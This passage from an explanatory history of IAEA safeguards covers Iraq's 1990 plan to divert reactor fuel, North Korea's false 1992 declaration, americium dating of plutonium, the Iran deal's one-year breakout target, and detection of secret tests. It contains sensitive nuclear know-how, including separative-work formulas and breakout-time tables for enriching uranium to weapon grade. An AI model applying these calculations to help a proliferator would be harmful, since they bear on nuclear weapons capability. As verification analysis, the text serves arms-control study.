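These rules would have made a great difference at Tuwaitha. An inspector could have asked to see the building with the separators and entered it the same morning, or reported a refusal. At Tarmiya, the rules would have helped only if someone had already suspected the site. The veteran in the PNNL interview objects when newspapers describe the Protocol as access "anytime, anywhere". Iraq accepted such terms after losing a war, and he doubts that any state would agree to them in a treaty.

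Export controls also changed in April 1992, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted a list of several dozen dual-use items, separate from its trigger list. The new list includes maraging steel, carbon fibre, rotor balancing machines, high-speed cameras and electromagnetic separators with a beam current of 50 milliamps or more. Before licensing a sale, the exporting government should get a statement of what the buyer will use the item for and where. It should refuse if the risk of diversion is unacceptable. Most of what H+H Metalform and similar companies sent to Iraq would now need a licence, though a rough iron casting ordered by an electricity company might still get through.

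### Judging the state as a whole

The IAEA now also assesses each state as a whole, rather than judging each plant by itself. For each state, its analysts list the possible routes to a bomb, from diverting declared fuel to building a secret plant, and estimate how long each would take. They sort the routes into those that need two years or less, two to five years, and more than five. The agency spends most effort on the short routes and on those that involve plutonium, HEU or the plants that make them. By June 2025 it had applied the latest version of this procedure to 45 states.

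IAEA staff look for undeclared steps by combining visits with trade data, scientific papers and satellite images, the kind of material nobody was reading in the 1980s. In 2025 the agency bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images and collected nearly 1,000 samples, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

The method depends on what the analysts think a state might try. If they had listed Iraq's options in 1985, they would probably have put electromagnetic separation near the bottom or left it out. Money also limits the method. The IAEA designed the new procedure to fit its existing budget, and for almost every state the expected number of visits has stayed the same or fallen.

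### South Korea's disclosures

South Korea was an early test of the Protocol. It signed in 1999, and the agreement came into force in February 2004. That August, as it completed its first declaration, the government told the IAEA that scientists at a state laboratory in Daejeon had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. They tuned the light so that only uranium-235 atoms would absorb it and become charged, then collected those atoms. The experiments produced about 0.2 grams of uranium, enriched to 10% on average and 77% at most. The government said it had not known about the laser work. South Korea also admitted to separating less than a gram of plutonium in 1982.

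Much of the credit goes to the Protocol. Before it came into force, South Korea had refused to let inspectors see the laser laboratories. Afterward, the government had to declare such research and expect visits to check. Sampling also helped, since cloths wiped in a Seoul laboratory in the late 1990s had picked up traces of plutonium.

The case shows little, however, about how the system would perform against a determined cheat. South Korea carried out the laser experiments after it had signed, and the agency learned of them four years later from the government itself. Iraq in the same position would not have declared them. Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's head, called the failures a matter of serious concern. The Board agreed in November 2004 but did not report South Korea to the Security Council, noting that the quantities were small and that there was no sign the work had continued. In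 2008 the agency gave the country its best rating, the broader conclusion, meaning it had found no diversion of declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities.

Guinea and Somalia brought the Protocol into force in 2026, which raised the total to at least 146 states. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Syria were among the 47 states with safeguards agreements that had no Protocol in force in mid-2025. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the agency has drawn the broader conclusion for 75 states and is still evaluating 63 others that have both a comprehensive agreement and a Protocol. Nuclear Engineering International reports that another 31 states had a comprehensive agreement but no Protocol in 2024. For those states, the agency could conclude only that declared material had stayed in peaceful use, which is all its routine inspections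 could establish about Iraq before the war.

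## Iraq's 1990 diversion plan and how soon detection must come

In mid-August 1990, about two weeks after Iraq invaded Kuwait, its leaders ordered scientists to extract the highly enriched uranium (HEU) from the country's research reactor fuel and build a bomb with it within six months, according to Albright. Iraq's hidden enrichment plants were still years from producing enough HEU for a bomb. The reactor fuel, held at Tuwaitha, was under IAEA safeguards, so taking it would have been a diversion from declared stocks, which inspectors had been visiting the site to detect.

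### A bomb between two inspections

Iraq kept the plan secret until August 1995, when Hussein Kamel fled to Jordan, prompting officials in Baghdad to describe it. The IAEA's *Huitième rapport du Directeur général de l'Agence internationale de l'énergie atomique* (1995), a report to the Security Council, gives the schedule. Work began in September 1990. The scientists were to start extracting the uranium immediately after the inspection due in November and finish before the next one, six months later.

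They would dissolve fresh and used fuel, recover the HEU chemically, enrich part of it further in 50 specially built centrifuges, and turn the uranium into metal. Other teams would make the explosive assembly and prepare a test site. Iraq knew how inspectors worked, partly because one of its physicists had served as an IAEA inspector, according to an article from the Middle East Policy Council, a Washington think tank.

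Iraqi officials said they had built and tested the extraction equipment by the end of January 1991. By then allied bombing had damaged Tuwaitha and other sites, and the extraction never began. In May inspectors accounted for all the fuel. The IAEA still judged the plan another violation of Iraq's safeguards agreement.

On the original timetable, Iraq would have had a bomb in February 1991, and inspectors would have discovered the loss in about May. But the work was running several months late, so if extraction had started in February, the inspectors would have arrived, or been turned away, before the bomb was finished. Albright thinks Iraq could not have completed a device before the summer or the end of 1991, and Iraq's own specialists told the IAEA that they could not have assembled one before the end of 1992. A visit in May would have given other governments between a few weeks and a year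 and a half to react. They would have had that time because of Iraq's delays, since the inspection schedule left Iraq six months without a visit.

### How much uranium Iraq had

Published accounts disagree about the material, but the IAEA's *Rapport sur la huitième inspection effectuée en Iraq par l'AIEA* (1991) settles the enrichment of the fresh fuel. The Soviet Union had supplied 68 assemblies enriched to 80% and ten enriched to 36%, all of which left Iraq by air in November 1991. Iraq also had 400 grams of fresh uranium enriched to 93%, in 23 fuel plates, and used fuel supplied by France and the Soviet Union.

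The Middle East Policy Council article lists the fresh Soviet fuel as almost 14 kg of uranium enriched to 50%. That could be the average enrichment only if each of the ten less enriched assemblies held about 15 times as much uranium as each of the others. In *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687*, Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate (1997) gave a total of 127 kg of uranium in reactor fuel. This total covers fresh and used fuel at every enrichment, so it is not the amount of bomb material.

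The most useful part of the stock was the fresh fuel and some French fuel that was easier to handle because it had spent little time in a reactor. The article puts the French fuel at 11.9 kg, enriched to 93%. If the article's weights are correct, the IAEA's enrichment figures imply that the fresh and French fuel together contained at most 23 kg of uranium-235, slightly less than the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg. That may help explain why inspectors came only twice a year, because the agency's timing rules apply to diversions of a significant quantity or more.

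According to an IAEA inspector cited in the article, the Iraqis were planning a core of about 18 kg of weapon-grade uranium. The stock would have provided one such core, with little left over. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* refers to plans for one or two weapons, but a second weapon would have required the more radioactive used fuel or a much better design.

### Conversion times and timeliness goals

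The IAEA times its inspections according to conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn a given material into metal bomb components. The conversion times below come from the IAEA glossary. The timeliness goals, which are the agency's targets for how soon it should detect a diversion, come from an earlier edition of the glossary, as quoted by Cochran.

| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
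|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or HEU metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium or HEU in unused fuel, powders, solutions or scrap | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or HEU in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235, and thorium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The intervals depend on how much work is still needed to turn the material into weapon components. Metal needs only casting and machining. Oxides and other compounds must first become metal, which adds days, and scrap takes longer because it needs purifying. Used fuel needs reprocessing first. Low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment, or time in a reactor followed by reprocessing.

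All these times assume that the state has secretly built the necessary plants, practised with substitute materials, and made and tested every other part of the bomb. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, because inspectors cannot rule out such preparations by counting fuel. The times do not include moving the material to the workshop or assembling the weapon.

The IAEA aims to detect a diversion in roughly the time the state needs to make the weapon components. A one-month goal requires about one inspection a month, because a state that can choose when to divert material will do it just after the inspectors leave, as Iraq intended. The IAEA may set longer goals where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country.

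### Whether the goals are too slow

Cochran accepts the conversion time for metal. He calculates that in July 1945 Los Alamos made the last HEU parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less, so he finds it puzzling that the detection goal for the same material is a month. For used fuel, he cites an Oak Ridge laboratory study that concluded a state could build a crude reprocessing plant in four to six months and have 10 kg of plutonium about a week after starting it. If the state built the plant before touching any safeguarded fuel, only that last week would count against the three-month goal. Low-enriched uranium could also reach weapon grade within weeks if a small centrifuge plant were ready.

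He also wants the significant quantities cut to about an eighth. The Natural Resources Defense Council, the American environmental group that proposed this cut, estimated that a highly skilled designer could get an explosion equal to 1,000 tonnes of TNT from 1 kg of plutonium or 2.5 kg of HEU. But it also estimated that a low-skilled designer would need about 6 kg of plutonium or 16 kg of HEU to make a bomb as powerful as Nagasaki's. The IAEA's values of 8 kg and 25 kg are only moderately higher. They are too high for an experienced weapons laboratory, but reasonable for a first bomb by a state like Iraq, whose planned core was about 18 kg.

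The agency defends its current numbers as planning values. Its advisers proposed them in 1977 as provisional guidelines, not requirements, and the significant quantities allow for the material a state would lose in processing. Safeguards are also meant to deter states through the risk of early detection, so an inspection can be useful even if it might come too late to stop a bomb. Cochran acknowledges that limited money and resistance from member states already keep inspections less frequent than the goals require. Smaller quantities and shorter intervals would widen that gap unless governments paid for more inspectors.

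His strongest point is that faster inspection would not solve the problem. Even if the IAEA noticed missing HEU metal on the day it disappeared, ten days would barely give its staff time to write a report, let alone give the Security Council time to act on it. He concludes that states without nuclear weapons should not have a significant quantity of separated plutonium or HEU, or any plants to make them. That would give much more warning, but it would also take away technology that the NPT's members believe the treaty entitles them to use.

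### Measuring the work of enrichment

For uranium that still needs enriching, analysts can estimate a state's breakout time instead of relying on the broad range of 3 to 12 months. Breakout time is how long the state would need to produce enough weapon-grade material for one bomb after deciding to do so. The calculation depends on separative work, which measures how much separating a plant has to do. It is expressed in separative work units (SWU), which have the same dimensions as kilograms.

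An enrichment plant splits its starting material, the feed, into an enriched product and a depleted remainder, the tails. Physicists assign each kilogram of uranium a value that depends on x, the fraction of it that is uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The value is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the uranium approaches either pure isotope. The function is defined this way because it makes the amount of work a given machine can do nearly independent of the enrichment of the uranium it processes. A centrifuge rated at 5 SWU a year can therefore do about 5 SWU of work a year on either natural uranium or uranium enriched to 60%.

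Let F, P and T be the masses of feed, product and tails, and f, p and t their fractions of uranium-235. No uranium disappears, so F = P + T and F·f = P·p + T·t. The separative work W is the total value that comes out minus the value that went in:

W = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f)

A significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235, the amount in 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. To produce this, a state that starts with uranium at 60% and leaves tails at 0.3% needs 41.7 kg of feed, of which 14.0 kg ends up as tails. The separative values per kilogram are 1.76 for the product, 5.77 for the tails and 0.08 for the feed. The separative work is therefore 48.8 + 80.6 − 3.4, or 126 SWU.

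Leaving more uranium-235 in the tails takes less separative work but more feed. A state in a hurry with a large stock would accept that waste, so the table shows two tails concentrations for each starting material. The times assume a plant that can do 5,000 SWU a year, is already running and never breaks down.

| Starting uranium | Tails | Feed needed | Separative work | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
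| Natural (0.711%) | 0.3% | 6.1 tonnes | 5,360 SWU | 13 months |
| Natural (0.711%) | 0.5% | 11.8 tonnes | 4,280 SWU | 10 months |
| 5% | 0.3% | 530 kg | 1,540 SWU | 16 weeks |
| 5% | 2% | 815 kg | 830 SWU | 9 weeks |
| 20% | 0.3% | 126 kg | 513 SWU | 37 days |
| 20% | 5% | 157 kg | 261 SWU | 19 days |
| 60% | 0.3% | 42 kg | 126 SWU | 9 days |
| 60% | 20% | 49 kg | 62 SWU | 5 days |

With tails at 0.3% throughout, enriching uranium to 5% takes about 71% of the work needed to reach weapons grade, enriching it to 20% takes about 90%, and enriching it to 60% takes nearly 98%. That is why governments worry about stocks at 20% or 60% even when the uranium is under seal.

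A 5,000 SWU plant need not be large. Marvin Miller, whom Cochran quotes, calculates that 1,000 centrifuges of 5 SWU each would fit in about 500 square metres and use less than 100 kilowatts of electricity.

The same equation explains why Iraq thought 50 centrifuges would be enough for its plan. Iraq expected 1,000 machines to make 10 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year from natural uranium, which implies about 2 SWU each, so 50 machines could do 100 SWU a year. Raising 14 kg of uranium from 80% to 93%, with tails at 50%, takes only 10 SWU and yields nearly 10 kg of product, so the 50 machines could have done it in just over five weeks. But Iraq still had to build them, and as of 1995 the IAEA had found no evidence of real progress. Iraq had apparently counted on foreign help with the carbon-fibre rotors.

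### What a breakout estimate leaves out

A breakout estimate covers only the time a state needs to produce enough enriched uranium, usually as a gas. The state must then convert the uranium to metal, shape it and fit it into a working device, which could take weeks if everything else were ready. The IAEA reported that Iraq could have had the HEU by the end of 1991, a year before the date Iraqi specialists gave for assembling the bomb. A warhead small enough for one of Iraq's missiles would have taken considerably longer.

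Breakdowns also slow enrichment. Throughout 1990, Iraq's electromagnetic separators at Tarmiya broke down frequently, and their beams often carried no more than 100 milliamps instead of the planned 150, according to Albright. Engineers at a plant designed for reactor fuel may also have to change the piping between groups of centrifuges before they can make weapon-grade uranium. After that, centrifuges reach full production within hours, while the older gaseous diffusion plants need months.

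The usual estimate assumes that a state uses its declared machines, where inspectors will notice the change. The state could instead move its enriched uranium to a hidden plant and finish enriching it there. Miller described how the operator of a declared plant could also understate its capacity and enrich extra, unreported uranium after the inspectors' monthly visit. When Cochran was writing in 2005, the IAEA had no way to check an operator's capacity figure. A hidden plant that started with uranium already enriched to 4 or 5% would need only a fraction of the machines required for natural uranium.

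Governments also need time to respond. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but did not vote to report the breach to the Security Council until September 2026. A breakout time of a few weeks therefore leaves enough time for military action or the threat of it, but hardly enough for sanctions.

### The one-year target in the Iran deal

In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The American government said the limits would lengthen Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year, and keep it there for at least ten years. The deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium with 5,060 of its basic centrifuges and keep up to 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67%, which contains about 200 kg of uranium.

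The separative work equation gives nearly the same answer if each centrifuge does 0.9 SWU a year, which puts the plant's capacity at about 4,550 SWU a year. Iran would need about 4,410 SWU for one significant quantity if it used the permitted stock first and natural uranium for the rest, with tails at 0.3%. That would take between 11 and 12 months.

The result depends heavily on the assumed centrifuges. Cochran's 2005 table rates the Pakistani design that Iran copied at 2 SWU, which would cut the time to about five months, but Iran's actual output supported the lower rating. Critics had a better argument about the roughly 1,000 more advanced centrifuges that the deal put into storage. At 5 SWU each, these would cut the enrichment time to under six months, although Iran would first have to reinstall them. For this reason, some critics put the true breakout time at about seven months.

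Opponents also objected that the target would expire. President Barack Obama acknowledged in April 2015 that better centrifuges could cut the breakout time almost to zero from about the deal's thirteenth year. He argued that Iran would reach that point much sooner without a deal.

The two sides also disagreed about whether a year was long enough. Supporters expected inspectors at the declared plants to notice a breakout within days or weeks, leaving most of the year for a response. Critics pointed out that international sanctions on Iran had taken years to have much effect, and that governments might spend months arguing over ambiguous evidence. A year was ample time to decide on a military strike after an open breakout, but it left little time for economic pressure to work.

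The one-year figure also did not apply to a hidden plant, where the time would start running without anyone outside Iran knowing. The deal addressed that danger separately from the breakout target, by having inspectors monitor Iran's uranium mills and centrifuge workshops for 20 years or more to make a secret plant harder to supply.

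## North Korea's false declaration of 1992

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 and should have had a safeguards agreement in force within 18 months, but the agreement did not take effect until 10 April 1992. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, repeats widespread reports that North Korea joined only because the Soviet Union made membership a condition of selling it power reactors, which never arrived. Meanwhile American intelligence had watched North Korea build a reactor at Yongbyon, 100 km north of Pyongyang, and in 1989 the press reported a suspected reprocessing plant there. The inspectors who arrived in May 1992 therefore had suspicions that their colleagues in Iraq had lacked in the 1980s. They also had better laboratory methods, and by July they had evidence that North Korea's declaration was wrong.

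### A declaration of less than 100 grams

The declaration of 4 May 1992 listed the Yongbyon reactor, which produces about 25 megawatts of heat, and two much larger reactors under construction. It also listed a "Radiochemical Laboratory", 180 metres long and six storeys high, which was really an unfinished reprocessing plant. North Korea said it had run the plant only once, in the spring of 1990, and had recovered just under 100 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods. Albright (1994) calculates in *North Korean Plutonium Production* that about 70 of the reactor's roughly 7,700 rods would have been enough to yield that amount. The declared plutonium was about a ninetieth of a significant quantity.

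Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the liquid waste, and wiped dust from inside the glove boxes where staff had handled the purified product. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, former IAEA officials recall that the North Koreans agreed readily because they did not know how much inspectors could learn from a swipe sample.

### How americium dates a separation

Freshly purified plutonium contains almost no americium. The americium that builds up later comes from one isotope, plutonium-241, which has a half-life of 14.3 years. Each plutonium-241 atom that decays becomes an atom of americium-241, which has a half-life of more than 430 years, so nearly all of the americium is still there a few years later.

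If a sample now holds P atoms of plutonium-241 and A atoms of americium-241, it held P + A atoms of plutonium-241 when someone last purified it. The number of years since then is

t = 14.3 × log₂(1 + A/P)

Suppose an inspector wipes a glove box in May 1992 and the laboratory finds 10.2 americium atoms for every 100 of plutonium-241. The formula gives an age of two years, which fits the declared campaign of spring 1990. A ratio of 15.7 to 100 would point to 1989, and 5 to 100 to 1991.

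The calculation needs only a ratio, so a speck of dust is enough. Poor purification can make plutonium look older than it is, because it leaves americium behind. Mixed dust can also mislead analysts, since equal amounts from 1989 and 1991 would give a ratio of about 10.3 to 100, which looks just like a single campaign in 1990. Analysts therefore need separate samples from several places. The agency's laboratories had such samples, and their results pointed to separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

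### Why the plutonium and the waste should match

When workers dissolve a batch of fuel, most of the plutonium goes into the product and a trace stays in the waste. Because reprocessing cannot separate isotopes, the plutonium in both should have the same isotopic mix, however well the plant works. The share of plutonium-240, which rises with time in the reactor, is especially useful for comparing the two.

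The share of plutonium-240 in the waste and the glove boxes differed from the share in the plutonium that North Korean officials had presented, so at least some of the waste had to have come from other fuel. Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, compared the waste and the plutonium to gloves that did not fit. The agency also calculated that the fuel had been irradiated more than North Korea claimed, which meant that each tonne had contained more plutonium.

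North Korea replied that old waste had become mixed with the new. Its scientists had separated a few grams of plutonium in 1975, using fuel from a Soviet-supplied research reactor. North Korea also said that the IAEA had not allowed for uneven irradiation inside the Yongbyon reactor. According to Albright, some American and IAEA officials thought these explanations might account for a few of the discrepancies, but not the glove-box results. The dating supports the officials' view of the glove-box results, because plutonium purified in 1975 would have contained more americium-241 than plutonium-241 by 1992.

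The samples therefore showed that North Korea had separated plutonium it had not declared, but not how much, because an isotope ratio is the same in a milligram as in a kilogram. The undeclared plutonium amounted to a few tens of grams at most if the extra fuel came from the research reactor, but could be several kilograms if the fuel came from the Yongbyon reactor. In January 1993 IAEA officials told the North Koreans that they could not rule out additional plutonium, "grams or kilograms", according to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993).

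The larger estimates depended on a long shutdown of the Yongbyon reactor in 1989. An American official said it lasted about 70 days, which Albright thinks was long enough to unload at least half of the 50-tonne core. The isotopes in the samples implied roughly 0.27 to 0.30 kg of plutonium per tonne of fuel, so 25 to 50 tonnes would have held 7 to 14 kg. The CIA thought North Korea might have enough plutonium for one or two weapons. Albright cautions that such estimates may be high, since no analyst wanted to underestimate the stock.

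### The hidden waste sites

Measuring the rest of the waste could have settled how much plutonium North Korea had separated. Reprocessing leaves nearly all the radioactive fragments of split atoms in the waste, and their amount shows how much fuel the plant processed and how long the reactor irradiated it.

American satellite photographs showed where that waste might be. One site near the research reactor had a concrete structure whose pattern of round and square holes closely resembled that of a waste store beside a Soviet-supplied reactor in Iraq. In later photographs, earth and newly planted trees covered it. The other site was a building about 150 metres east of the reprocessing plant. It had two storeys in early photographs, and trenches suggested that pipes ran to it from the plant. Later photographs showed only the upper storey, with earth piled around the lower one. An American official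 told Albright that the camouflage dated from shortly before the inspections began.

Inspectors had visited this building in September 1992, after North Korea offered to show them any site they wished. They saw a one-storey building under military control and had no equipment for finding a basement. When the agency asked to return and take samples below ground, North Korea withdrew the offer. It said both sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear programme, and it objected to the IAEA's use of third-party information.

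The agency answered that its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore information about where it might find an explanation. It added that a site's military status did not exempt it from inspection, and later offered to discuss how to protect military secrets. North Korea's objection had some basis. The United States had troops in South Korea and no peace treaty with the North, and the agency could not know what information the Americans had left out. But the first evidence came from the IAEA's laboratories, and a visit would have tested both the American and the North Korean claims.

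### A special inspection refused

On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection of both sites, saying that North Korea's information was inadequate. He then showed the Board of Governors the satellite pictures, the first time it had seen evidence of this kind against a member state. On 25 February the Board called access to the sites "essential and urgent" and asked Blix to report back within a month.

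North Korea first replied that it could not consider receiving inspectors, because the United States and South Korea were holding a joint military exercise and its supreme commander had declared a "state of semi war". On 12 March it gave three months' notice that it was leaving the NPT. The Board found it in non-compliance on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council. The Board based this finding on North Korea's refusal of access, which nobody could dispute, and not on a claim that it had hidden a particular amount of plutonium.

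Detection had taken about two months from the first inspection, and the formal finding had taken another nine. On 11 May the Council voted 13 to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to call on North Korea to comply, but it imposed no penalty. In June the United States persuaded North Korea to suspend its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. For the next year inspectors could do little more than maintain seals and cameras.

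### The fuel that held the reactor's history

The fuel in the Yongbyon reactor offered another way to find the missing plutonium. North Korea said it was essentially the original core, loaded in 1986. If operators had secretly replaced it in 1989, the rods would show about five years of irradiation instead of eight. The IAEA wanted to measure a few hundred rods from chosen positions. The positions mattered because a rod at the centre receives several times as much irradiation as one near the edge, so a lightly irradiated rod might be a replacement or an original from near the edge.

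On 12 May 1994 North Korea told the IAEA that it had already begun unloading the core. It had said the job would take two months, but it worked round the clock with a second machine that Western intelligence had not known about. Nearly half the fuel was out by 27 May. North Korea offered to let inspectors sample the rods later, in the storage pond, where nobody could tell which part of the core they came from. The inspectors refused, and on 2 June the IAEA declared that it could no longer select the rods it needed.

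The Board suspended technical aid worth about $250,000 a year, and North Korea left the IAEA. The United States sought UN sanctions, but China and Japan resisted and North Korea warned that sanctions would mean war. Former President Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June and obtained an offer to freeze the programme in return for talks.

### The Agreed Framework

The two governments signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea would shut the reactor and the reprocessing plant, stop work on the two larger reactors and eventually dismantle them all. In return, an American-led consortium would supply two light-water power reactors, costing about $4 billion, and heavy fuel oil until those reactors were ready. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon continuously to check the freeze.

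North Korea did not have to open the waste sites until a significant part of the reactor project was complete, just before the delivery of key nuclear components. Fischer expected the wait to last at least five to seven years. He concludes that the United States chose to accept uncertainty about past plutonium production to stop further production. Critics said that North Korea was receiving modern reactors for stopping something it had already promised not to do, and that other states would copy it.

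The trade looks reasonable given what North Korea was building. Albright projected in 1994 that the two smaller reactors would produce about 240 kg of plutonium, or 30 significant quantities, between 1995 and 2002 if construction went to plan. During the freeze North Korea produced no plutonium at Yongbyon, and it never finished either of the larger reactors. The undeclared plutonium from before 1992 was enough for one or two bombs at most.

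### Why the deal collapsed

In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a programme to enrich uranium for weapons. North Korea denied having admitted it. The consortium suspended the oil deliveries from December. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* records that North Korea announced on 12 December that it was lifting the freeze, began cutting seals on 22 December and ordered the inspectors out on 27 December. It declared its withdrawal from the NPT effective on 11 January 2003, counting the notice it had suspended in 1993 as almost fully served. Members of the treaty have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council again in February, and in April the Council expressed "concern".

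American officials blamed North Korean cheating. They had good grounds, since A. Q. Khan had supplied centrifuge technology and North Korea showed visiting American scientists a working enrichment plant in 2010. It is less certain how advanced the enrichment programme was in 2002. By 2007 American intelligence officials had only moderate confidence that North Korea was pursuing production-scale enrichment.

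North Korea blamed the United States for breaking the bargain, and cited the oil cut-off when it restarted its plants. The first light-water reactor was due in 2003, but workers did not pour its concrete until August 2002. President George W. Bush had also called North Korea part of an "axis of evil" that January, which made the promised diplomatic relations seem unlikely.

Carlson (2020), in *IAEA Safeguards in North Korea*, writes that the agreement did not specifically address undeclared enrichment plants, and that inspectors could not look beyond Yongbyon and one reactor site at Taechon until much later. In his view, the agreement "collapsed on this very issue".

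Carlson's explanation accounts for the dispute but not for the decision to stop the oil. North Korea's enrichment programme was probably years from producing enough material for a bomb. The fuel stored at Yongbyon since 1994 held about 25 kg of plutonium, and Albright had estimated that the plant could extract it in as little as three and a half months. The United States and its partners responded to the slower threat, enrichment, by stopping the oil. This ended the freeze that had kept North Korea from extracting the plutonium. North Korea said in 2003 that it had reprocessed the fuel.

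Even without the enrichment dispute, the two sides were close to a confrontation over the waste sites. The IAEA said it needed three to four years to verify the 1992 declaration, and the consortium planned to deliver the first key nuclear components in mid-2005. Verification therefore had to start by about 2002, but North Korea had refused even to discuss a programme for it.

North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. Inspectors returned in July 2007 to monitor a second freeze. It covered the same five plants as the first and again excluded all sites outside Yongbyon except Taechon. The inspectors left for the last time on 16 April 2009.

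### The programme in 2026

The IAEA now follows the programme through satellite images and published material, including North Korean propaganda. In a report dated 28 August 2026, it identified a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon by comparing state media photographs of a visit by Kim Jong Un with satellite images of the building under construction. The plant has centrifuges on two floors and room for up to 28 cascades (linked groups of centrifuges), according to The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026). An annex at Kangson, near Pyongyang, appears to have started enriching uranium in January.

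Nobody outside North Korea knows the new plant's output. The hall that the Americans saw in 2010 had six cascades, with a total capacity of 8,000 SWU a year, according to their hosts. If the new cascades perform as well, 28 of them could make about seven significant quantities of weapon-grade uranium a year from natural uranium. At the 60% operating rate that Albright assumed, the old reactor makes about 5 kg of plutonium a year.

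On 18 November 2026 Rafael Grossi, the agency's current Director General, told the Board that North Korea had also extended the original Yongbyon enrichment plant. Work on the extension began in mid-September and the exterior was complete by late October, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026).

North Korea also still uses the plutonium route. According to India Strategic, Grossi said in March 2026 that the old reactor was probably in its seventh operating cycle, and that the Radiochemical Laboratory had run between January and September 2025, probably to reprocess fuel from the sixth. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6* (2026) lists both as still operating in September, along with a light-water reactor that North Korea built itself. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of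 Activities at North Korea’s Yongbyon Site* (2025) points out that the light-water reactor could also make weapon-grade plutonium if the operators put uranium targets in it.

In April 2026, Grossi estimated that North Korea had a few dozen warheads, according to BusinessWorld's *UN watchdog says North Korea is boosting nuclear weapons capacity* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists had estimated about 60 in March, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*. North Korea maintains that the IAEA has no legal right to interfere in a nuclear-armed state outside the NPT.

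## Detecting nuclear work and tests from a distance

Inspectors have not worked in North Korea since 2009, so other governments have to watch its programme from outside. They photograph buildings, sample the air and record vibrations in the ground. Most of these methods began as tools of national intelligence. For example, the United States detected the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 by sampling the air.

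### Dust from the first Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union exploded its first nuclear device on 29 August 1949 at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, and kept the test secret. American analysts thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The CIA repeated this estimate three days before President Harry Truman announced the test (Burr 2009).

On 3 September an American weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska with paper filters that trapped dust. *The Detection of Joe 1* (Northrup and Rock, 1966), named after the American nickname for the bomb, reports that one filter gave 85 counts a minute on a radiation counter. The alarm threshold was 50, down from 100 until the previous month. All 111 earlier alarms had natural causes, so the Air Force sent up more planes to check this one, and they collected over 500 radioactive samples by 16 September.

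When uranium or plutonium atoms split, the fragments include radioactive isotopes of barium, molybdenum and other elements. A bomb makes these fission products all at once and in known proportions. Each then decays at its own rate, so the ratio between two of them shows how old they are. If the half-lives are T₁ and T₂, the original ratio was R₀ and the ratio is now R, the age is

t = log₂(R₀/R) / (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)

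Molybdenum-99 has a half-life of 2.75 days and barium-140 one of 12.75 days, so the ratio of molybdenum to barium halves every three and a half days. If it has fallen to a quarter of its original value, the explosion happened a week ago.

Chemists at Tracerlab, a private contractor, dissolved the filters, separated the elements and worked out a date from each. Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* explains that the dates agree only if all the isotopes formed at the same moment. A reactor makes them over months, so debris from a reactor accident would give conflicting dates. Tracerlab's estimate was within an hour of the true time. That accuracy was probably partly luck, because the Air Force's report gave a range of 27 to 30 August.

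The US Navy collected rain from an aluminium roof on Kodiak Island, Alaska. Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford recall in *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* that they settled the dust out of the water with aluminium sulphate, as waterworks do. The samples contained enough plutonium to show what kind of bomb the Soviet Union had tested.

The United States nearly had no such system. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, found in 1947 that nobody was watching for foreign tests and pressed the armed forces to start. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime bomb laboratory, doubted that planes could catch debris so far away. In mid-September 1949, while the chemists were still at work, a Pentagon research board ordered a halt to spending on the programme.

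### Shafts in the Kalahari

The 1963 test-ban treaty moved most testing underground, where the rock traps nearly all the debris. But an underground test requires a deep shaft, and satellites can photograph the drilling before the test.

In July 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed a drilling site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert, and a second satellite observed it again. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Jimmy Carter that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test. The American draft reply, *Response to Soviet Message on South Africa* (Christopher, 1977), includes a request for the site's coordinates. According to *Geolocating the Kalahari Test Site* (Arms Control Wonk, 2015), a South African officer who spied for the Soviet Union later claimed to have been the real source.

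American analysts then had to work out what the site was for. Lawrence Livermore Laboratory's *South Africa Motivations and Capabilities for Nuclear Proliferation* (1977) describes a drilling rig, a tower over a hole with a high screen around it, a concrete pad under a plastic dome and an airfield. The analysts considered a mine, but saw no sign of an ore body and could not explain the dome. They also considered a missile site, but the site had no fuel store and the supposed launch tower stood over a hole. They settled on an underground test site under construction, although they could not rule out a dummy built for political effect.

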